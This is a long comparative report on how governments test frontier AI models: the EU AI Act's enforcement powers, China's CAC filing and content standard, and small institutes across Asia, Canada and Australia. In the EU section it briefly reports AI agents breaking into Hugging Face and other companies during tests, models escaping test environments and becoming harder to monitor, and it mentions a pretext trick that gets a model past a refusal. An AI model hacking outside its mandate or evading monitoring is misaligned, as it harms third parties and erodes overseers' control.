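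The bill's practical problem is testing capacity. The Institute for Security and Technology observed that an earlier proposal for compulsory testing by the centre set a deadline after which a developer could release its model even if the testers had not finished. With such a deadline, a small budget would allow developers to release models before testing was complete. Without one, it would cause a queue, and companies would press officials to cut tests short.

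Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect after 18 months, but the commerce secretary's power to halt a model by emergency order would begin almost at once. Eighteen months is a reasonable time to hire and train a few hundred specialists, but at the rate the British institute reported in May, the cyber tasks that models can complete would grow twelvefold in that time. Until the specialists are in place, the secretary might not have enough testers to know when to use the emergency power.

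Congress can override a veto of any of the three bills only with a two-thirds vote in each house. Any bill not passed by 3 January 2027, when the present Congress ends, will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the next Congress, which Democrats will control.

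## How does the European Union divide the work?

The European Union already has the kind of law that Congress is still debating. Its AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, makes companies responsible for evaluating their own AI and lets public authorities check the results. The Act has separate rules for products that use AI and for general-purpose models, and different authorities check each.

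### Products and models

The product rules apply to "high-risk" systems. Some are components of goods that the EU already regulates, such as medical devices and lifts. Others are meant for uses that the EU lists as sensitive, such as ranking job applicants or scoring people's credit. Before selling a high-risk system, its maker has to show that it meets requirements for accuracy, data quality, human oversight and other matters.

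For most of the listed uses, makers assess their own systems and declare that they comply. The main exception is biometric systems such as face recognition, whose makers can do this only if they have followed official European standards. Otherwise a notified body, a testing organisation that a member state has authorised, must assess the system. Many notified bodies are private firms, such as Germany's TÜV companies, while others belong to the state. If a product needs a notified body's approval anyway, as many medical devices do, that body also checks the AI inside it.

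Notified bodies resemble the evaluators that California plans to recognise, except that some European makers will have to use one. The maker usually chooses and pays the notified body, the same arrangement that produced false pollution reports in Gujarat.

The high-risk rules do not apply yet. The Council of the EU's *Position of the European Parliament adopted at first reading* (2026) contains the June text of a simplification law, and Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. Makers have little to assess themselves against without standards, and Christoph (2026) explains in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* that the Commission, the EU's executive, had linked the delay to the readiness of standards and testing bodies.

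Notified bodies have no role in the rules for general-purpose models. Article 55 requires developers of the most capable models, those that pose "systemic risk", to evaluate them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American FRONTIER Act of July 2026. The Commission's AI Office supervises these developers directly. Christoph thinks direct supervision avoids a weakness of EU data protection law, which 27 national authorities have enforced slowly and unevenly.

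### Outside evaluators under the code of practice

Article 55 says little about how to evaluate a model. A code of practice from July 2025 fills in the details for companies that choose to sign it. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI signed it, but Meta did not. According to Christoph, the Commission has told companies that don't sign to expect more requests for information.

The code asks signatories to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate a model for systemic risks, in addition to the company's own tests. A company can skip this step if the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process. It can also do so if it searched early for a qualified evaluator, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and found none, but it then has to allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. After release, signatories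 are supposed to give outside evaluators free access to the model, including a version with the fewest safeguards.

The second exception could matter a lot, given the shortage of evaluators. A developer that offers little time or strict confidentiality terms might honestly report that nobody suitable applied and still release the model.

The AI Office is now trying to define "qualified" and "independent". On 15 July 2026 it presented a draft scoring system to experts from 19 organisations. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* describes the draft, under which evaluators would need to be experts in the danger they are testing for and free from the developer's managerial, financial or operational influence. The Office says its views may still change. Published scores would make it harder for a developer to pick a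 friendly or inexperienced evaluator, and might in practice work much like accreditation.

### What the AI Office can do

Developers' duties under these rules began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, when all four of its main powers took effect.

| Article | Power | Public record of its use by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Request documents and information | Requests to more than 30 companies |
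| 92 | Evaluate a model, with its own staff or appointed experts | None |
| 93 | Require a developer to comply, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model | None |
| 101 | Fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None |

Christoph explains that Article 92 lets the Office evaluate a model when the documents it has received are insufficient, or when its Scientific Panel warns of a systemic risk. The panel consists of 60 independent experts, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The Office is therefore not meant to test new models routinely, whereas the UK institute tries to test the strongest ones before they come out.

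When the Office does decide to evaluate, it can demand far more than the British testers can. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the procedure. It entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The Commission can require access to a model's source code, its weights (the numbers that training produces) and the computers that run it. It can ask for all the access that the developer's own employees have. It can also make the developer switch off logging so that the company cannot watch the tests.

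The Commission can appoint outside experts from a standing list, from the Scientific Panel or through an ordinary tender. It must first consider their ties to AI companies, including contracts with any developer over at least the previous 12 months. This could be awkward, because people usually learn to test frontier models by working with the companies that build them. But such a contract does not automatically disqualify an expert, and a developer can object to an appointment but cannot veto it.

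If the Office finds a breach or a serious risk, Article 93 lets it order changes or take the model off the market. Before that, it can discuss the problem with the developer and make any promises the developer offers legally binding. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, in which companies often end an investigation by offering to change their behaviour.

The regulation also lets the Commission temporarily keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings, if there is an urgent risk of serious damage. This is roughly the power that British MPs want and that the US government improvised with an export-control letter. The Commission also needs initial evidence that the developer has broken the Act, so an alarming test result would not be enough by itself.

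A fine of 3 per cent of Anthropic's annualised revenue of $81 billion would be about $2.4 billion. However, the Act uses turnover from the previous financial year, so a fine imposed in 2026 would have been much smaller because Anthropic's revenue has grown so quickly.

### The first four months

The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls "technical compliance dialogues" the Office's first tool of choice and says the Office may use its formal powers if these are not enough. The Office had held such dialogues with developers for a year before enforcement began.

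Days before the powers took effect, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, and Anthropic then disclosed that some of its models had hacked three companies during cybersecurity tests. According to a story carried by Euronext, EU officials told reporters that both developers had informed them before going public. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article for a Chinese business outlet, reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of OpenAI's incident from a company blog post. The accounts may be compatible if OpenAI told the Commission shortly before publishing and nobody told Parliament.

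On 24 August the Office sent its first formal requests for information. They went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, according to Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026). Developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their duties under Article 55, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

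By November the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic further questions. It asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

It is unclear whether the Act covers these incidents. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question for models that escape a test environment. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces, excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping" before they reach the market. A developer could argue that this exclusion covers an unreleased model in a test. That argument would be weaker for Sol, OpenAI's flagship and one of the models that attacked Hugging Face, if customers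 could already use it. The Commission also expects developers to notify it while they are still developing one of the most advanced models, which suggests it thinks its supervision can start before release.

The answer matters beyond these two cases because, under a broad reading of the exclusion, the Office would have no authority over the most capable models while only their developers used them.

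### Thirty-six people

The Office's unit for evaluating advanced models had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). That is about one person for each company that received a request for information, and about a third of the number of technical experts at the UK institute. A second unit, which handles regulation and compliance, brought the total to 71. Politis reports that the Commission expects to add about 40 posts across the two units in 2027.

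The Office also enforces the AI Act's rules for chatbots and other systems whose makers also built the underlying model, and for AI inside very large online platforms. Christoph cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommended having at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

The Office fills some of the gap with outside help. In 2025 it invited bids for technical assistance worth about €9 million, less than a tenth of what Britain initially gave its own testers. The work was divided into lots for dangers such as cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. The Office has also appointed Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, to advise it on testing. The contracts and the adviser provide methods and opinions, but the Office's own staff still have to decide what to test and whether to trust the results.

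### Waiting for Mythos

The EU's best-documented access to the strongest American models has come through ENISA, its cybersecurity agency, and through negotiation. In May 2026 a Commission spokesman said that OpenAI had offered access to its model, but that talks with Anthropic had not reached that stage, according to KFGO. *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the American export order in June cut ENISA off from Mythos. Some American companies, including Cisco, kept their access to an earlier preview version.

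On 10 September a Commission spokesman confirmed that ENISA was testing Mythos 5. Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026) reports that selected partners had received the model three months earlier. Mythos 5 was still not on general sale, so this was pre-release testing in a narrow sense, but any danger to those partners, or from them, had existed all summer. ENISA had also received OpenAI's latest models, including GPT-6 Astra, according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). The spokesman did not say whether ENISA received them before the public did.

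Anthropic granted the access five weeks after the Commission gained the power to demand it. The power may have helped, since a company has more reason to agree to a request that could soon become an order. The spokesman credited "constructive engagement", and the United States had also removed an obstacle by lifting its controls in July. ENISA's expertise is in cybersecurity, so the AI Office would not learn much from its tests about biological weapons or about whether a model deceives its developers.

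### France, Germany and Ireland

The AI Act leaves member states free to build their own testing bodies, and they have made different choices. France announced INESIA, its national institute for AI evaluation and security, on 31 January 2025, just before it hosted an international AI summit in Paris. Despite the name, INESIA is not a new agency. The prime minister's secretariat for defence and national security steers it together with the economy ministry, and four existing public bodies do the work:

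- ANSSI, the cyber-defence agency
- Inria, the national institute for computing research
- LNE, the national laboratory for measurement and product testing
- PEReN, a government team that analyses digital platforms

The French government set up INESIA to unite expertise it already had without creating another legal structure. This was quick and cheap, and it brought together people who know how to attack computer systems and people who know how to test products. But each member body keeps its own duties, and presumably its own priorities, so INESIA cannot move staff to an urgent test as easily as a single institute could. It also has no power of its own to demand access to a model, a power the AI Act gives to the Commission.

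Germany has concentrated on supervising products. In November 2023, during the negotiations over the AI Act, it joined France and Italy in proposing that developers of foundation models regulate themselves through codes of conduct. The three governments argued that the risks lie more in how people apply AI than in the technology itself. That view supports checking products such as hiring tools and medical devices over testing the models they run on.

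In February 2026 the German cabinet approved a bill to carry out the AI Act. It makes the Federal Network Agency, which already regulates telecommunications and energy, the main supervisor of AI products, while sector regulators keep their roles. The government wanted to avoid a new bureaucracy and give companies a single point of contact. The bill does not set up a national team to test frontier models, so Germany would rely on the AI Office for that.

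Ireland, a much smaller country, has spread the work more widely. In September 2025 it named 15 existing authorities to apply the Act in their own fields and planned a small national office to coordinate them. The government reasoned that sector regulators already understood the industries that would use AI. Many American technology companies have their European headquarters in Ireland, so data protection law made the Irish regulator responsible for overseeing much of their conduct across the EU. The AI Act instead makes the European Commission responsible for overseeing general-purpose models.

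Other countries have been slow to take even basic steps. Member states had until August 2025 to tell the Commission which authority would be their single point of contact. By March 2026 only eight of the 27 had done so, as 高 reports from a briefing by the European Parliament's research service.

### Can legal power make up for a lack of testers?

The AI Office can check compliance with some duties without running a model. It can ask a company whether it reported an incident, looked for an outside evaluator or published a summary of its training data, and the company risks a fine if its answer is misleading. The Office has also opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers, who may know things about a company that no test would reveal. Britain's institute has more scientists but cannot compel any developer to answer.

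Documents are much less useful for judging whether a model is dangerous. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’*, argues that developers still decide what "safe" means, which evaluations count as conclusive and when to stop testing. They do not have to disclose that these were choices. The decision about when to stop can change a result completely. In the British tests, Mythos Preview kept improving up to the limit of the computing budget, so a developer that stopped earlier could have truthfully reported weaker capabilities. An official who has run such tests would know to ask about the budget.

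Martino Lena proposes a public list of these choices, which would show where developers differ without telling them what to decide. Pour Demain and other groups asked for more in an open letter to EU leaders in November. They noted that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, such as how much computing power they used and their evaluation results. They called for the EU to build the capacity to check these claims, and for the Commission to follow its questions with evaluations and, if necessary, fines.

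Even writing the order to hand over a model takes technical skill. The Commission has to specify the tools, components, conditions of access and deadline, and may need to set a minimum connection speed. Officials can do this well only if they already know which test they want to run. If they forget to ask for a version without safeguards, they may end up testing the safeguards rather than the model itself. A similar lack of expertise weakened American oversight of the Boeing 737 MAX.

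The Commission could hire evaluators for each case, and a standing list of experts would make this faster. But the Commission would still be competing with developers, who need the same small group of evaluators under the code of practice.

A European order would be harder to enforce if Washington objected, because a fine might not persuade a company to break its own country's law. The Commission's powers were not yet in force at the time of the June export order, so nobody has tested what would happen if a company faced both an EU demand and an American ban.

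Hungary has proposed putting EU safety teams inside the frontier developers, which would let officials continuously observe models that never reach the market. The SAFE AI Act would do something similar in the United States. If the AI Office divided its present evaluation unit among five developers, each would get about seven people, and the unit would have no one left in Brussels to read their reports.

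## How do China, Japan, Singapore and other states evaluate AI?

The European Commission can test a model when a developer's documents leave doubts. Chinese officials routinely test chatbots and other generative AI services before release. They look mostly at what a model will write, above all about politics, and much less at whether it could help someone build a weapon. Japan, South Korea, Singapore, India, Canada and Australia have set up small institutes that cannot stop a release.

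### How a Chinese service reaches the public

China's 2023 rules require a security assessment for generative AI services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people. In practice, this covers nearly every chatbot or image generator open to the public. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, enforces the rules through a procedure called filing.

Official texts reveal little about how filing works. Bit Wise, in *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, pieced it together from policy documents and from interviews in 2024 with lawyers who had guided companies through it. (Bit Wise is the pen name of a contributor to the newsletter ChinaTalk.) The usual course is this:

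1. The company tests its own model and submits a report, along with its test questions, its list of blocked keywords and other documents.
2. It creates accounts that let the provincial office of the CAC try the model before release.
3. Officials test the model themselves. Some lawyers said the CAC had outsourced this work to other agencies, but Bit Wise could not find out which.
4. If the officials are dissatisfied, the company adjusts the model and they test it again, sometimes over several rounds.
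5. The CAC accepts the filing and publishes the name of the service.

Some of the lawyers said that provincial offices run tests, while others said that the offices only forward documents to Beijing. Practice may differ between provinces.

Scholars disagree about what to call this system. Angela Huyue Zhang describes it as a fairly light registration requirement, while Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment considers it closer to licensing, because regulators withheld acceptance until they were satisfied with a model. The interviews support Sheehan's view. A company cannot formally fail, but it can spend a long time repeatedly testing and adjusting its model without getting permission to launch.

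The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) had accepted 190 generative AI services by August 2024. By 31 October 2026 the total was 1,245, according to its notice *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). The notice also reports 955 applications built on already approved models. These applications only have to register with a local office, and their makers must show users which approved model they run on.

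In September and October 2026, the CAC accepted 133 new services, more than two a day. Two years earlier, one lawyer had told Bit Wise that the agency was struggling with the volume and might reserve the full procedure for riskier models. Chinese officials are unlikely to examine each service as closely as Britain's institute examines a model that worries it, which may take several weeks.

The procedure also doesn't cover some models. It applies to services for the public, so companies face looser requirements if they sell only to other businesses, and they don't have to file models that only their own researchers use. Bit Wise adds that some companies may launch abroad while they wait for a decision at home. Foreign customers could then use a Chinese model before Chinese officials have finished testing it.

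### Developers write the questions

A company's own tests follow a national standard, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), issued by the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China. It took effect on 1 November 2025. State bodies, universities and companies drafted it together. The drafters include the national cyber-emergency centre CNCERT and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security, as well as Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, DeepSeek and MiniMax, companies that must themselves pass the tests.

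The standard specifies what kind of test questions each developer should write, how many, and what score to reach, but it does not include a common set of questions.

| What the test checks | Questions the developer writes | Smallest sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the model's answers are acceptable | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% acceptable |
| Whether it refuses questions it should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
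| Whether it answers questions it should answer | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused |

People check one sample of at least 1,000 answers, and software checks another. Developers have to update all three sets of questions every month. They also keep a library of at least 10,000 blocked keywords, which they update every week.

The third test stops a developer from passing by making its model refuse every sensitive question. The test questions must cover China's political system, history, culture and ethnic groups, among other subjects, so a model must be able to discuss them acceptably.

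Testing starts with the training data. Before collecting text from a website or other source, a developer checks a sample and must reject the source if more than 5% of the sample is illegal or "unhealthy". Later, people check at least 4,000 items of the finished data, and at least 96% of them must be acceptable. Most Western evaluations cover only the finished model.

The pass mark for answers is an average over all subjects, so it gives weak protection against a rare but serious failure. If a developer writes the minimum of 2,000 questions and 50 of them (2.5%) cover terrorism and extremism, the model could answer all 50 unacceptably and still pass easily by doing well on the rest. An average is more reasonable for keeping the overall amount of objectionable text low, which is probably the purpose of the pass mark.

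A company could also write easy questions, but companies submit their questions along with the answers, and officials then run their own tests, whose content they do not publish. Bit Wise, in *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*, calls compliance with the standard necessary but not sufficient for approval. The standard is officially only a recommendation, but provincial regulators often ask for more than it specifies. NetEase, a Chinese company that helps others comply, advised developers to write 5,000 to 10,000 questions instead of 2,000 and to show a refusal rate of at least 97%.

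Developers in China may hire an outside firm to run the tests, but industry insiders told Bit Wise that almost nobody does. As a result, this part of China's system has hardly any private evaluators. The developer writes and runs one set of tests, and the state runs another and makes the decision.

Bit Wise noted that the May 2024 draft of China's standard did not require anyone to try to trick the model. For example, a model might refuse a direct question about the Tiananmen Square protests but answer if the user claimed to be studying foreign misinformation. The final standard still tests answers using banks of questions, but it also requires companies to watch for malicious input once a service is running. A separate Chinese standard covers resistance to attacks on machine-learning systems.

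### What the questions are about

The standard lists 31 types of risk in five groups:

- content that violates "socialist core values", such as incitement to subvert the state, damage to the national image, terrorism and pornography (8 types)
- discrimination, for example by ethnicity, sex or age (9 types)
- commercial violations, such as infringing intellectual property (5 types)
- violations of other people's rights, such as defamation or breaches of privacy (7 types)
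- inaccurate or unhelpful answers in sensitive services such as medical information (2 types)

Many of these would concern a European regulator too. But developers have to write at least 50 questions for each type in the first two groups and only 20 for each of the others, and the test of refusals covers only those first two groups. Bit Wise concludes that political censorship is what matters most in the standard.

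The choice of regulator helps explain this. The CAC mainly controls online information, and its head, Zhuang Rongwen, is also a deputy head of the Communist Party's Propaganda Department, according to the Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. When chatbots arrived, the Chinese state already had an agency with the staff and legal authority to review what companies publish. It had no comparable agency for biological weapons or for AI systems that escape human control.

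None of the 31 types is about a model's ability to design a pathogen, write malware or copy itself. A technical document from February 2024 contained an instruction for developers to pay attention to such long-term dangers, without explaining how, but the draft standard that followed omitted it. Version 2.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework, from the national cybersecurity standards committee and CNCERT, included the dangers again in September 2025. It covers the misuse of AI for cyberattacks and for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, as well as loss of control. The Asia Society calls it the closest thing China has to an official list of frontier risks, but listing these risks is not the same as testing models for them before release.

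China's procedure could be adapted to test for these dangers. Chinese officials already get access to a service before release and can block it, which is more than British ministers have secured in three years of voluntary agreements. But the Chinese officials would need new test questions and people able to judge the answers. A chatbot's explanation of how to make a pathogen more contagious may contain no forbidden political term, so a censor without training in biology might not notice a problem.

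The public learns little from any of this testing. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) summarises a study by the research firm SemiAnalysis of 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. The researchers could match a published safety result to only 31 of the models, and nine of those results were available by launch. The companies may have tested the other models privately, and they had to test any that they offered as public services in China. Those results go to the regulator, so foreign governments and customers who download a Chinese model cannot read them.

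### Laboratories with expertise but little authority

Several Chinese institutions test for dangers that the filing procedure leaves out. The most official is the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry. It is central to standards, safety evaluations and companies' safety commitments, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China. Companies can register for its assessments, and ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* describes the first batch for 2026.

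CAICT's publications give only a partial view of its safety testing. Its safety benchmark has covered a model's "appeal for power" and "inclination for anti-humanity", but ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)* notes that the update for early 2025 gave results only for hallucination, a model's tendency to present false statements as facts. In the results that CAICT included in a report that November, all fifteen models hallucinated more than 10% of the time. These results are useful to customers but don't measure power-seeking.

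The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research centre that also builds models, published a framework for managing frontier risks in July 2025 with Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence also tests AI systems. The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance is a newer centre led by Zeng Yi, a scientist at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. In *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) found that evaluations by such institutions range from checks for text that harms the national image to tests of whether a model can advise on making dangerous chemicals. They add that the quality of these evaluations is sometimes unclear.

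These laboratories influence the rules. Zhou Bowen, who directs the Shanghai laboratory, chairs the AI safety group of the national cybersecurity standards committee. His vice-chairs come from CNCERT, CAICT, a police research institute and a state centre for testing information security, according to another issue of AI Safety in China. At the group's first meeting, Zhou called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance".

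The Chinese testing laboratories cannot decide whether a model is released. The Asia Society describes an "expertise-authority gap" in which the people who know most about testing AI lack power and the agencies with power lack specialists. It finds the same gap in the United States. The Chinese laboratories also seem to lack the close ties with the police and with specialists in cyber and biological security that would let them test models under classified conditions. They appear to work less closely with AI companies than American government testers do.

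Chen (2026) reported in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* that Chinese authorities began building their own safety benchmark in July 2026. It covers data leaks, hallucinations and other problems. A common benchmark would at least let officials compare models on the same questions, which they cannot do when each developer writes its own.

### An association for talking to foreigners

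When Britain, the United States and others founded safety institutes, China had no obvious counterpart to send to meetings. *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts* used public sources to identify several government-linked bodies that did similar work. In February 2025, prominent experts combined most of these bodies into the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which they launched alongside the international AI summit in Paris.

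The association's role is to represent China "in dialogue and collaboration" with similar institutions abroad, according to its website, which is quoted in DigiChina's *What do we know about China’s new AI safety institute?*. It also advises the government, but it does not test models. Its members include CAICT, the Shanghai and Beijing laboratories and Tsinghua University, where the association has its listed address. Its leading figures include Andrew Yao, a winner of the Turing Award in computer science, and Fu Ying, a former deputy foreign minister.

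Singer and colleagues suggest two reasons for the association's network design. With a network, the government doesn't have to choose one institution over its rivals. China can also take part in discussions of catastrophic risk without placing new demands on its developers, at a time when its leaders want AI to drive economic growth. The founders include scientists who have warned about these dangers for years, so the association is not just for diplomatic show. Still, AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* describes obstacles to turning the association's ambition into influence.

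An agreement between a foreign government and the association would not bind the CAC, which can hold back a model, or oblige any member laboratory to share its tests. But the association does give foreigners someone to talk to. In July 2026 it organised a closed-door evening discussion on frontier AI and critical infrastructure that covered evaluation and standards, according to Tsinghua University's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”* (2026).

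### The plans of 2026

China still has no comprehensive national AI law, as Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) noted in November. The filing procedure rests on narrower rules, mostly about online services. On 3 November Wang Ruomeng, an official at the state planning agency, said the government would speed up work on such a law and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems.

A life-cycle standard would apply from research to everyday use, and so might reach models that no member of the public can try. Zhou (2026), in *如何应对人工智能就业替代风险*, reports several other plans from the same briefing that affect evaluation:

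- The government will develop evaluation, consulting and certification services to help companies comply at lower cost.
- Regulators will be encouraged to accept one another's results, so that a company does not have to repeat a test for each ministry.
- Developers should disclose safety risks promptly and report incidents and vulnerabilities to the authorities.
- Companies will be able to try out AI in "regulatory sandboxes", where officials relax some rules under supervision.

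Certification services could give private evaluators a role they have so far lacked in China. But none of the plans Zhou reports would create a body to test frontier models. New tests will most likely come from the standards committee, which made the safety of AI agents one of six priorities for 2026. AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* describes a report that proposes eight new standards for agents, including one on how to test their security. The report deals mainly with near-term problems such as data leaks and the unauthorised use of tools, but it also includes some measures to limit an agent's autonomy and let people intervene.

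### Six small institutes

Few other governments in the region have tried to review AI services before release. Most started instead with an institute and a modest budget. The figures below date from each institute's launch or planning stage, and the dollar values use approximate 2025 exchange rates.

| Country | Host | Staff or money | Rough value per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | Information-technology Promotion Agency | About 23 staff | n/a |
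| South Korea | Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute | At least 30 staff; 10–20 billion won a year | $7–14 million |
| Singapore | Nanyang Technological University | S$10 million a year | $8 million |
| India | Hub under the electronics and IT ministry | Up to 200 million rupees to start | About $2 million, once |
| Canada | Innovation ministry | C$50 million over five years | $7 million |
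| Australia | Industry department | A$29.9 million over four years | $5 million |

The four annual budgets add up to between $27 million and $34 million. Britain's institute alone has about $80 million, according to the Associated Press. None of the six institutes can demand a model from a developer on its own authority.

*Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, a study led by Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) for the World Internet Conference, assessed how well 24 countries were prepared for frontier AI. Most did relatively well on institutions and organisation, but worse on technical evaluation and on checking whether companies comply. Fewer than 30%, or at most seven countries, had stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses. Because the study relied on public information, it would miss a secret testing programme and might overrate an institute that does little in practice.

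### Japan and South Korea help companies test

Japan opened its institute in February 2024 inside a public agency that promotes information technology and cybersecurity. A council and a steering committee connect it to the ministries, and a small secretariat does the work. Its main early products were guides. One explains what to look for when evaluating an AI system, such as harmful output, unfairness or leaks of personal data. Another explains how to organise red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. The institute later released software to help companies run such tests themselves.

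This fits the government's wider policy. Japan's 2025 AI law contains no fines. It lets the government look into cases where AI has harmed people's rights and give companies guidance. Ministers have said they want Japan to be the easiest country in the world in which to develop and use AI. A guide serves that aim better than an inspection, since companies can use it without waiting for an official, but it teaches the state little about any particular model. With about two dozen people, the institute could hardly have done much more, and the national AI plan of December 2025 called for strengthening it.

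South Korea put its institute in a government research laboratory outside Seoul in November 2024. Its first director, Kim Myung-joo, presented it as a partner that would help Korean companies reduce risks and compete abroad, not as a regulator. Some Korean companies build large models, so the institute has domestic ones to examine. In December 2025 the science ministry announced the results of a safety evaluation of a model from Kakao, the company behind the country's main messaging app. The institute worked on the evaluation with a telecommunications standards body and university researchers, comparing the model with foreign ones of similar size.

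Korea's institute has a stronger legal basis than Japan's, under the AI Basic Act that took effect in January 2026. Developers of models trained with at least 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, the same threshold as in the American FRONTIER Act of July 2026, must assess and reduce the risks and report to the science ministry. Developers still do the testing. The maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,000, and the ministry promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing fines. A large company would hardly notice such a fine, though it might care about a public finding that it broke the law.

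### Singapore introduces companies to testers

In May 2024, Singapore designated an existing research centre for digital trust at Nanyang Technological University as its AI safety institute. This gave the state researchers quickly, without the need for a new agency. The Infocomm Media Development Authority, the government body in charge of digital industry, works with the university and runs most of the practical testing programmes. Singapore has no general AI law, and companies take part in the testing by choice.

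The authority's best-known programme focuses on applications more than the models behind them. In February 2025, the authority and a foundation it had set up to promote AI testing began a pilot that matched 17 organisations using generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. Each pair first worked out what could go wrong in that particular use. For instance, if a hospital uses AI to summarise patients' records, the summary might omit an allergy or invent a diagnosis. The tester then designed and ran tests for the failures the pair had identified.

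The hospital would have learned little about this danger from a general benchmark. The pilot's participants found it difficult to decide what to test, often lacked suitable test data, and sometimes could not find the source of an error by checking only the final output. Many used a second AI model to grade the answers, which saves labour, but people must still check the grader. The government turned the pilot into a continuing programme in July 2025.

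Singapore wanted the pilot to help establish testing norms and build a market of testing firms. Illinois, by contrast, made audits compulsory before there were many auditors. Singapore's testers depend on customers who would like good results, as the pollution auditors in Gujarat did. But the Gujarat plants needed a favourable report to avoid punishment, whereas a Singaporean company that volunteers for a test mainly wants to know whether its product works. Testers would have a stronger incentive to inflate results if the government later required these tests before a product could be sold.

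The programme's testers see an American or Chinese model mostly as a customer does, through an application, so Singapore does not learn from the programme whether the underlying models are dangerous. The authority has tested models more directly for cultural and linguistic bias, in an exercise with partners from other Asian countries. A small state has an advantage in this kind of testing because the developers know less about how their models behave in Malay or Tamil.

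### India spreads the work around

India announced its institute in January 2025, after consultations with companies, universities and civil-society groups had moved the plan away from regulation and towards setting standards and identifying risks and harms. Under its "hub-and-spoke" model, a small centre in the government's national AI programme sets the themes, and universities, technical institutes and firms carry out the projects. India has no AI law that would let the institute demand access to a model, and government guidelines from November 2025 advised against passing one for now.

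The minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, justified the institute by pointing to India's conditions. Its research was to use Indian data and reflect the country's social, economic and linguistic diversity. A model that treats English speakers fairly may do badly with Indian names, castes or languages, and foreign institutes have little reason to check. Projects under the programme have worked on removing unwanted information from trained models, detecting deepfakes, auditing algorithms and reducing bias.

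Spreading the work lets the government draw on engineers across a large country for little money, without competing with AI companies for full-time staff. But separate research projects cannot easily evaluate a new model at short notice. Most of the projects also produce evaluation tools rather than evaluations, so the state would still need someone to use the tools and act on the results.

### Canada and Australia pay for a seat and a second opinion

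Canada and Australia have each funded an AI safety institute, although neither government can expect its own companies to supply many frontier models to test. Canada has world-class AI researchers but only one well-known developer of large language models, Cohere, and Australia has no frontier developer.

Canada promised an AI safety institute in April 2024, as part of a C$2.4 billion package that went mostly to computing power for its AI industry, and opened it that November. The institute is part of the innovation ministry. Academics propose some of its research projects through the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, while the National Research Council, a government laboratory, works on questions that the government sets. Canada expects to use its strength in research to better understand the risks of advanced AI, and to give citizens and businesses more reason to trust the technology.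 A planned AI law lapsed in January 2025 when the prime minister suspended Parliament, so the institute has had to rely on cooperation.

Australia took much longer, signing the Seoul statement in May 2024 but announcing its institute only in November 2025. Kate Conroy, who also leads work on responsible AI in the Royal Australian Air Force, became its general manager. The government wants the institute to monitor and test new AI systems, share what it learns, and advise ministers and regulators on risks. A week after announcing the institute, ministers published a national plan that relied on existing laws and dropped an earlier proposal for mandatory safeguards on high-risk AI.

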